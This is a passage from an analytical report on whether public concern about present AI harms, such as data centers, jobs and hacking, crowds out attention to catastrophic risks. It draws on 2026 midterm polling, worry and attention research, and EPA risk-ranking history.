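A quarter of Americans said they were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, but only 2 per cent chose it when respondents could pick only three threats. It is easy to express concern about every item on a list, and one person in ten in the 2023 survey was concerned about all nine threats. The share naming AI also fell sharply when picks were limited, and AI dropped below asteroids. The two surveys asked about different things, and the second came before the warnings of September 2026, but together they suggest that many people worried about AI and few considered it a leading threat.

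Naming a threat also raises concern about it. People should be at least as concerned about a category of threats as about one threat in it, but polls have found less concern about the category. In 2023, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before listing any causes, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Once it listed causes, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. In early 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adults, found that 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would do so. A month later, slightly more (45 per cent) were concerned about AI in particular.

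This makes the results for less publicized hazards hard to interpret. Almost as many people picked a volcano or tsunami (15 per cent) as picked AI, but they were choosing from a list and some may have had tsunamis in mind, so the result doesn't show that people often think about supervolcanoes. Neither survey mentioned an engineered pandemic, one of the dangers that worry specialists most. Someone who picked "a pandemic" may have been thinking of Covid-19, so we can't tell from that answer whether they would pay to keep a laboratory or a terrorist from releasing something worse.

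The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans don't ignore the possibility of an AI catastrophe, but weak evidence about how they treat dangers that rarely make the news. The most useful hint about those dangers may be that concern about AI fell 10 points in twenty months after the open letter of 2023, while the technology kept improving. If concern about AI can fade that quickly, a hazard that no famous people warn about would probably get even less attention when the public has to think of it unprompted.

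## Does concern about AI survive when people must rank issues?

People can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival without ranking it against crime, prices and war, which they may say worry them just as much. Setting an agenda forces choices, because money, legislative time and votes are limited. Salience is how prominent an issue is in someone's mind when they choose or vote, which is different from how worried they say they are when asked. Many people can be concerned about an issue that has very little salience.

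The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 tested whether concern about AI would lead voters to rank it above other issues. The timing was favorable for fear of an AI catastrophe to influence votes. About five weeks earlier, Quinnipiac had found that most Americans were concerned about AI and human survival, and AI company leaders had recently called publicly for slower development. Yet hardly any voters ranked AI as their top issue. Voters did oppose data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in almost every place where they were on the local ballot.

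### Where AI ranked in the midterms

Concern about AI was fairly common when people could name several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from October 8–12, in which 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues in their vote. The figures were 85 per cent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the Iran war. These five figures add up to 337, so people named more than three of the five issues on average, and they could include AI without leaving another issue out.

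Similar issues topped other lists. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's October survey. Thirty per cent of registered voters told Gallup that data center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 per cent for the situation in Iran. Hartig (2026) reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84 per cent of registered voters in a Pew survey called the economy very important to their vote.

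In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues were again at the top. An open question measures salience better than a list, because people may pick issues from a list that they would not have thought of themselves.

Far fewer people chose AI when they could give only one answer. In an NBC News poll discussed in *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), 3 per cent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a survey by the firm TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI, in which data centers came 14th out of 15 issues. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's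 votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

Polls of people who had just voted made the subject look far more important. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major one. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and about a quarter considered AI data centers crucial. The table shows how much the answers depended on the question.

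| Poll | Subject | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers | Crucial or major factor in vote | 56% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI | Among the most important issues in vote | 35% |
| Gallup, October | Data center construction | Extremely important to vote | 30% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | Crucial | About 25% |
| NBC, October | AI data centers | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
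| TrueDot, October | Data centers | Most important issue in vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI | What drove vote | 1% |

An experiment by TrueDot explains part of this range. TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33 per cent said data centers had influenced them. With about 976 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points, and this gap was 24 points. OpenAI's sponsorship can't explain the gap, even though the company had an interest in a low figure, because both halves were part of the same survey.

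The exit polls therefore probably exaggerate how many votes the subject swayed. Questions that allow only one answer understate its effect, because an issue can influence someone without being her main reason for voting. Lundry concludes that data centers were a real issue but not the main one, which fits the evidence better than either the 56 per cent or the 1 per cent alone.

Even a small group of voters can matter in a close race. A voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if 1 per cent of voters switched in the same direction because of AI, the margin would move by 2 points. If 3 per cent switched, it would move by 6. The real effect must be smaller, since many voters in this group would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

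None of the questions in the table was about extinction, and most were about buildings rather than the technology inside them. In Cygnal's survey, people who voted mainly out of fear of an AI catastrophe should have chosen AI, as should those who voted mainly over its effects on jobs or electricity. If people answered accurately, at most 1 per cent voted mainly out of fear of catastrophe.

Yet when Cygnal asked in the same survey which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The two results don't conflict, because respondents could recommend a crackdown without giving anything up. Their answers are good evidence that a crackdown would be popular, but they don't show how many people would punish a politician who failed to deliver one.

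### What people voted against

Local votes on data centers were new in 2026. In April, Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb, approved restrictions by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). At about that time, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the whole year. On November 3 there were 41, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other large projects.

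In Lundry's broader count, the restrictive side won 46 of 47 measures, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. These voters are a tiny part of the national electorate, and many of the places had a particular reason to vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents collected signatures after the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and then overturned the decision by about 80 per cent to 20. But voters elsewhere felt much the same. In the CBS exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data center in their community, as did 62 per cent of Republicans.

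Most of the reasons people gave were practical. In the TrueDot survey, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, 15 per cent harms from AI, 15 per cent strain on the power grid and 13 per cent water use. When survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent raised environmental damage and 15 per cent quality of life, including noise (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about the environmental effects of AI rose from 41 to 53 per cent in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

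These are the visible, near-term harms that critics of public input expect voters to prioritize. The local results don't prove crowding out, because voters weren't asked to choose between stopping a data center and preventing a catastrophe, or between lower bills and safety tests. A town can refuse to rezone farmland, but it can't make a company in San Francisco test its models for the ability to design a virus.

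Better evidence would come from a race between a candidate who was strict on data centers but lax on AI safety and one with the opposite views, or from a legislature that dropped an AI safety bill to make time for one on electricity prices. The midterms may well have included such cases, but the local vote results can't show whether they did. Those results show only that people will turn out against a harm they can picture if the ballot lets them stop it.

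Some of the opposition may have come from fear of AI itself. In a discussion reported by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. A proposed building nearby is about the only part of AI that such voters can vote against. On this reading, local ballots gave people an outlet for worries about the technology, although 15 per cent in the TrueDot survey is not a large share. Stopping one building is also a poor way to reduce the risk from AI when the developer can move to another county.

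In the TrueDot survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited data centers themselves. People seem to have resented being left out of decisions as well as the decisions' effects, which gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's argument that participation matters for legitimacy.

Support for a measure depended on how directly it addressed data centers. The table groups 46 of the 47 measures that Lundry counted.

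| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on process that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The last row is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public will be enthusiastic about AI safety. Laws to prevent an AI catastrophe consist largely of testing, reporting, outside review and other procedures, and the disaster they are meant to stop is hard to picture. But there were only five such measures, and without Harwood the average would be 57 per cent. These rules also restrict developments unrelated to AI, so some people may have opposed them to protect property rights.

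Distance had a similar effect in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. Nationally, 40 per cent supported building data centers and 40 per cent opposed it, but 52 per cent opposed building them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. A global catastrophe would affect every town, but few people experience the risk as local.

### Ranking the harms of AI

Comparing AI with the cost of living may be too severe a test. Someone could choose a candidate because of prices and still want the government's work on AI to focus on the worst outcomes. Polls that compare different harms from AI are more relevant to how a fund or agency already devoted to AI would divide its effort.

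Extinction came last among five risks in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a report on an October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The poll asked whether the growth of AI created a high risk of each:

- hacking of secure computer systems, 73 per cent
- the loss of many jobs, 65 per cent
- people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 62 per cent
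- greater economic inequality, 54 per cent
- human extinction, 33 per cent

This order is sensible if "high risk" means "likely". AI systems have already broken into computers, while even specialists who are alarmed about extinction usually consider it less likely than not. A person could rank the five harms this way and still want to spend most on preventing the last, because it would be by far the worst. A third of Americans saw a *high* risk of extinction, which is more surprising. The figure was 40 per cent among Democrats and 24 per cent among Republicans, another sign of the partisan gap in concern about AI.

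A Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose between two concerns about AI. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Researchers who study existential risk from AI have concentrated heavily on systems that escape human control, but human misuse could also cause an existential catastrophe. For example, a terrorist could use AI to design a plague, or a government could use it to make its rule permanent. Greater concern about misuse is therefore not evidence that people neglect the worst cases, because the poll asked about the cause of the harm and not its size.

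In the AP-NORC poll on regulation, support for human control was nearly equal to support for protecting workers, which is evidence against the idea that people care about jobs and ignore loss of control. But respondents could call both aims extremely important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would choose if the government could pursue only one. They could also have taken "human control" to mean something as ordinary as having a doctor check a computer's diagnosis.

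Among AI issues, the public rates extinction as less likely than everyday harms, but as an aim it gives control of the technology about as much weight as jobs. A fund reserved for AI risks would probably spend less on rogue systems if the public ran it than if current specialists did. It might not spend less on catastrophes overall, especially if those included cyberattacks and biological weapons.

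### Does low salience leave officials free to act?

Defenders of public input can reply that AI doesn't need to be anyone's top issue. Officials can act on broad but shallow support, because large majorities favor regulation and few people would vote against a politician for imposing it. Preventing a catastrophe might even be easier if it isn't an election issue.

Two state laws support this reply. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. Both require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so legislators were concerned with more than utility bills and noise. Yet data centers were practically a non-issue as late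 as 2025, according to Reason. Legislators therefore passed laws on catastrophic harm before the voter backlash against AI began, and with little electoral pressure.

When voters give an issue low priority, officials are also free to do nothing about it. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and kept his standing with most voters. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left states free to act, but Congress still hadn't passed a comparable safety law of its own by the midterms. When voters aren't watching, officials' own convictions and organized political spending have more influence. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025 and supported candidates in both parties.

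Senior congressional staffers saw little pressure from voters over AI. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent chose AI and data centers. Neither party had a strong reputation on AI, either. Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* reported that 51 per cent of Americans agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy.

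By November, ignoring the subject looked riskier. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, had both become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which scored every member of Congress on AI policy, counted 13 AI "boosters" among the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost.

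It is doubtful that they lost their seats because of AI. It was a terrible year for Republicans, and 13 out of 15 would be striking only if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who survived. Reason argues that data centers mattered a great deal, but it also reports that Democrats who featured them in ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set anyone apart. Democrats may also have run those ads in harder races.

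Politicians can react to an issue without proof that it changed votes. The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda in Congress. But the incentive is strongest for regulating data centers. In Newsweek's scores, the two parties' average positions were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers. A member of Congress who wants voters to notice her work on AI therefore has more reason to sponsor a bill on electricity prices than one on testing models for catastrophic risks, even if nearly all her constituents would approve of both.

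## Does attention to present harms displace attention to catastrophe?

The votes against data centers don't show whether acting against a more visible harm reduces the concern or resources given to catastrophic risks. Crowding out requires two dangers to share something limited, which could be people's capacity for worry, the attention of the news and legislatures, or money. Any of these can change without the others. Someone may stop talking about a danger but still worry about it, and a government may keep funding research on a danger that has dropped out of the news.

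### Is worry limited?

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources. Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change, suggesting that people worry less about the climate when another danger becomes more pressing. In an early test, researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. The farmers then worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

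Recessions seemed to have a similar effect. In a British study, Lorraine Whitmarsh found that people thought climate change much less severe in 2008 than in 2003, and she attributed the drop to the looming financial crisis (cited in Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023, *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*). IIASA's *What makes people care about environment* describes an analysis of 25 European surveys from 2009 to 2019, which associated high incomes and low inflation with more concern about the environment. But many other things change over five or ten years, so these studies can't isolate the effect of economic worry.

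Covid-19 was a better test because it was sudden. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As worry about Covid-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. An earlier poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reported that people who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to be more worried about climate change too. This fits a rival theory, affect generalization, in which fear of one threat can spread to others.

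Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, the second time after three months of lockdown. Three of the four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Climate change was chosen as the bigger future threat to the world by 55 per cent of respondents, and Covid-19 by 33 per cent. The two were almost level as threats to Britain.

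War doesn't seem to displace worry about climate change either. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those who reported a relatively low impact. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. The war may not have caused it, since anxious people could give high answers to both questions. The survey also asked about personally suffering bad weather within three years, which is not a remote catastrophe.

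Marasco and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They applied a model of competing species to surveys from 31 European countries and concluded that concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 60.6 per cent of the time. But the surveys measured salience rather than worry, because people could name at most two issues. Anyone who already had two could add the economy only by dropping one. The model also gives 60.6 per cent for the effect of other worries in general. Its result depends on how the environment's share of answers changed relative to "other", "none" and "don't know", so it can't identify the economy as the cause.

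The pandemic studies are more useful here because they test whether an immediate harm reduces worry about a slower and larger one, which is the direction that matters for tail risks. It mostly doesn't reduce worry about climate change, but that result may not carry over to every catastrophe. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry after years of publicity. Most people have never worried about a supervolcano, and these surveys don't show whether a newer concern, such as AI, is as durable.

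### Do warnings about AI extinction distract from its present harms?

In debates about AI, critics usually argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions, fake videos and lost jobs, rather than the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

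The researchers randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Those who read headlines saw five, each with a short opening text. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

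The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-values are adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
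| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm suggests distraction, and it falls just short of statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. The simple average of the two impact results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction was probably slight. If anything, the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of ordinary harm, which again looks like fear spreading.

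Participants in every group took immediate harms more seriously than existential ones, judging AI more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Some people may have given both a high score because a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one outcome would be thousands of times worse than another.

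Hoes and Gilardi showed that a few minutes of reading about catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about present harms. They didn't establish whether years of news about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe, which is how public input might crowd out tail risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as support for a general rule that worries about AI reinforce each other. The rule may well be true, but it goes beyond what Hoes and Gilardi tested.

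One group read only about immediate harms, so the same data could help to show whether those headlines lowered people's ratings of existential risk. The article reports estimates only for the extinction headlines, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could check. There seems to be no published experiment designed to test this.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence. They argue that campaigns centered on extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that public concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, present harms could draw in people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. But concern about AI in general isn't the same as concern about catastrophe. Someone who joins a campaign to protect her job may leave when the government protects it. Several of these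 researchers also work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and a message that recruits people may not lead them to support work on the worst risks.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction within individuals, but points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions can neglect a danger even if everyone in them still worries about it.

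### The limits of news and legislatures

In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that social problems compete for space in "public arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings, so one problem can gain space only if others lose it. Seriousness alone doesn't determine how much space a problem gets. Drama and novelty help, and a problem that has been in the news for months can lose space to a newer one.

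Evensen and colleagues used the pandemic to measure this in about 124 million tweets sent from Britain. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell 56 per cent as a share of the total, from 0.145 per cent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 per cent from March to August. The highest monthly share in the second period (0.085 per cent) was below the lowest in the first (0.104 per cent).

This was more than a matter of one large topic diluting all the others. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.511 per cent of the total from March to August. If they had taken space from every other topic in proportion, the share for climate would have fallen only to

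0.145 × (1 − 0.01511) ≈ 0.143 per cent.

Many tweets about the pandemic didn't use the word "covid", but even if pandemic tweets had made up 10 per cent of the total and displaced all other subjects proportionally, climate's share would still have been about 0.13 per cent. People must have cut back on tweeting about climate much more than on most other subjects. Lockdowns may be part of the reason, because they stopped the marches and school strikes that people had been tweeting about.

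Sisco and colleagues found the same shift in 82,000 news articles and 17.6 million tweets, where more attention to Covid-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* also links rising Covid-19 cases to less discussion of climate change on Twitter, though it interprets the drop as evidence of limited worry. Limited attention is the better explanation, because the surveys found that worry did not fall and tweets are a poor measure of worry.

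In Sisco and colleagues' data, however, attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to Covid-19, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A story seems to displace unrelated subjects and draw attention to related ones. If so, news about fake videos or AI hacking might draw some attention to the danger of losing control of AI, and away from asteroids and engineered plagues. This extrapolates from one very unusual event, but it suggests that attention to AI's present harms is less likely to crowd out AI catastrophe than to crowd out other tail risks.

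Losing attention can matter even if people remain worried. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment on support for fossil fuel taxes in 17 European countries. About 28 per cent of people supported the taxes without a reminder of the climate crisis, and about 40 per cent with one. When the reminder also mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression, support was only about 30 per cent, close to the level without a reminder. Rinscheid and Koos's *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* reports a 2022 survey of 5,438 people, which found that the economic effects of the war in Ukraine didn't make them less willing to act on climate. The two results are compatible if a competing crisis mainly weakens new appeals and doesn't change settled opinions.

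A legislature can attend to more problems than a single person can. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that governments handle many problems at once by leaving them to specialized committees and agencies, but that leaders can take up only a few at a time. They found that spending on most American federal programmes changed little in most years, while a few had sudden, very large changes. They argued that this happens because officials ignore a problem for years, then notice it and overcorrect.

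Related subjects may compete more than unrelated ones in a legislature, unlike in the news. A bill on electricity prices and a bill on testing AI models for dangerous abilities may need the same committee, the same few staff members who understand AI and the same week on the calendar, while a bill on asteroids probably needs none of these. Legislators can avoid the conflict by putting both AI measures into one bill, but then the less popular part is easier to drop in negotiations. Counting hearings and bills before and after the 2026 midterms would show whether this competition is happening. The pandemic studies can't show this because they measured talk, not legislation.

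### When is money a fixed pie?

A research budget is a fixed pie when someone sets the total first and public interest can't change it. Even then, a danger doesn't lose everything that another gains. Take an invented fund that spends $10 million on fake videos, $20 million on catastrophes and $70 million on other work. If the public wants another $10 million for fake videos and the fund cuts everything else in proportion, catastrophes lose

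20/90 × $10 million ≈ $2.2 million.

Work on catastrophic risks could lose the whole $10 million if nobody on the committee defended it. But if the same alarm brought in $15 million of new donations, the fund could meet the demand in full and have $5 million left to share out, including about $1.1 million for catastrophes.

In the early 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health began reserving about a tenth of its budget for AIDS, a disease whose patients had campaigned hard for research. Congress doubled the agency's budget between 1998 and 2003, so funding for other diseases could grow alongside funding for AIDS. After that, the budget failed to keep up with inflation, and reserving money for AIDS left less for research on other diseases. The agency dropped the rule in December 2015.

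Campaigners can sometimes find money outside the budget that usually funds their cause. In the early 1990s, Congress had capped domestic and defense spending separately, so supporters of breast cancer research couldn't simply move money from weapons to the National Institutes of Health. Instead, they got $210 million for breast cancer put into the Army's 1993 budget. Public pressure had increased total funding for medical research, though presumably at the expense of something else the military would have bought.

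Public concern seems to create demand for new spending. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people see Covid-19 and climate change, found that those who felt more threatened by either danger were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it. Respondents didn't have to say what the government should cut to pay for the research, so the result is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. But governments can borrow or raise taxes instead of cutting other spending, and they often do when the public is frightened.

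A foundation usually can't increase its total spending when the public becomes enthusiastic about a cause, because that enthusiasm doesn't give its donors more money. Manheim's objection to democratic funding is therefore strongest for private foundations. If a government responded to alarm about fake videos by hiring people to test AI models, some of them could also look for catastrophic dangers at little extra cost.

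Concern about present harms could crowd out attention to catastrophic risks, worry about them, or money for them. Loss of attention has the best support, and loss of worry has very little. Catastrophic risks are certain to lose money only when the total is fixed and the public's preferred cause gets a larger share. A tail risk is most exposed when it is unrelated to the harms in the news and depends on a single donor's budget. Supervolcanoes fit this description better than AI does.

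## What happened when public opinion shaped policy on other hazards?

Public concern has influenced American policy on pollution and natural disasters for decades, and researchers can compare that concern with specialists' risk rankings or with later losses. For asteroids and pandemics, they can compare what people say they want with what governments do. These cases also show how officials treat a danger when the public isn't pressing them about it.

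### Toxic waste and global warming

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked roughly 75 of its senior managers and experts to compare the risks from 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987. According to EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), an issue of the agency's magazine, the group ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and damage to "welfare", such as economic losses. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls, and they didn't try to combine the four rankings into one.

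Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the results with Roper Organization polls taken between 1984 and 1986. The table shows 11 of the 15 hazards in the public's ranking.

| Hazard | Public's rank | EPA staff's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Water pollution | 2 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
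| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High to medium |
| Oil tanker spills | 5 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health |
| Pesticides in food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Genetic engineering | 12 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |

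The public ranked global warming last, while the staff ranked it high because it could affect the whole world. Allen thought that people found its distant consequences hard to imagine, had nobody to blame, and mostly hadn't heard of it. He expected them to rank it much higher once they heard about it. Critics of public input fear this kind of ranking, which put a global danger at the bottom of the list and leaking drums of chemicals at the top.

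By contrast, the public ranked chemical plant accidents third, well above where the staff put them. A major accident is rare but can kill thousands of people, as a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had done in December 1984. So the public gave more weight than specialists did to a sudden disaster that had recently been in the news, and less weight to a slow one that hadn't been.

The agency's priorities matched the public's ranking more closely than its own staff's. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), in which 39 outside scientists, engineers and managers reviewed the earlier study, explains that people complained to Congress about a problem they could see, Congress passed a law about it, and the agency spent the money it received on carrying out that law. As an indication of the scale, GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, states that the agency expected national costs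 connected with Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000.

Other work seems to have suffered. Adjusted for inflation, the agency's operating budget, which excludes Superfund, fell from $1.7 billion in 1979 to $1.0 billion in 1983 and did not recover until 1991. Alvin Alm, a former deputy administrator, recalled in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that large cuts to most programmes had made room for new ones on hazardous waste. This looks like crowding out, but Ann Gorsuch, the administrator who made the cuts, also believed the agency could "do more with less" and might have cut the other programmes anyway.

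It is also hard to tell how much of the spending public opinion caused. Congress created Superfund in 1980, before Roper's polls, and a large cleanup programme itself could have made people more worried about waste.

### Was the public wrong about toxic waste?

The staff's ranking is an imperfect standard because the task force measured the risk that remained under existing controls. A hazard could rank low because the government was already spending heavily on it, as Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, noted when the report came out. A low ranking therefore doesn't show that the government should cut that spending.

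The staff and the public also answered different questions. GAO warned that the two rankings were not directly comparable because one came from an opinion poll. Allen added that the task force had deliberately left out factors the public cares about, such as whether people choose a risk and whether it falls on them unfairly.

Fairness could explain much of the concern about waste. In Roper's polls, 76 per cent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 36 per cent knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and 16 per cent thought such a problem was close enough to threaten their health. So most people who were alarmed about waste must have been worried mainly about others.

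The public might disagree with specialists about which hazards to address first without misjudging the odds. Suppose 10,000 people near waste sites each have a 1-in-1,000 lifetime risk of cancer from the waste, while 200 million people each have a 1-in-100,000 risk from indoor air. The waste would cause 10 cancers and the air 2,000, so an agency trying to prevent as many cancers as possible would start with the air. But each person near a waste site would face 100 times the risk, usually because of something a company had done. A voter could reasonably want the government to help those people first.

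The specialists' estimates were uncertain too. In 1991 the agency estimated that damage to the ozone layer could cause another 200,000 American deaths from skin cancer over 50 years, 21 times its previous forecast. And as Alm pointed out, even a correct ranking of risks wouldn't settle how to spend the money, because some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others.

The public probably ranked global warming low simply because people were uninformed, as Allen said. Successful controls don't explain the low ranking, and few people in the 1980s could have considered the risk carefully and decided that it mattered little.

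Specialists had noticed the danger, but the agency had done little with that knowledge. *Reducing Risk* criticized the agency for making "very little effort to anticipate environmental problems" or to act before they occurred. Agency staff had little freedom to do so because about a dozen major laws determined most of the agency's work. But Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed internal bureaucratic tendencies and poor data as well as the laws and public pressure.

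William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, tried to base its priorities on risk but had limited success with Congress, which controlled the budget. GAO recommended that Congress consider relative risk when funding the agency, but later closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented".

### Paying for relief instead of preparation

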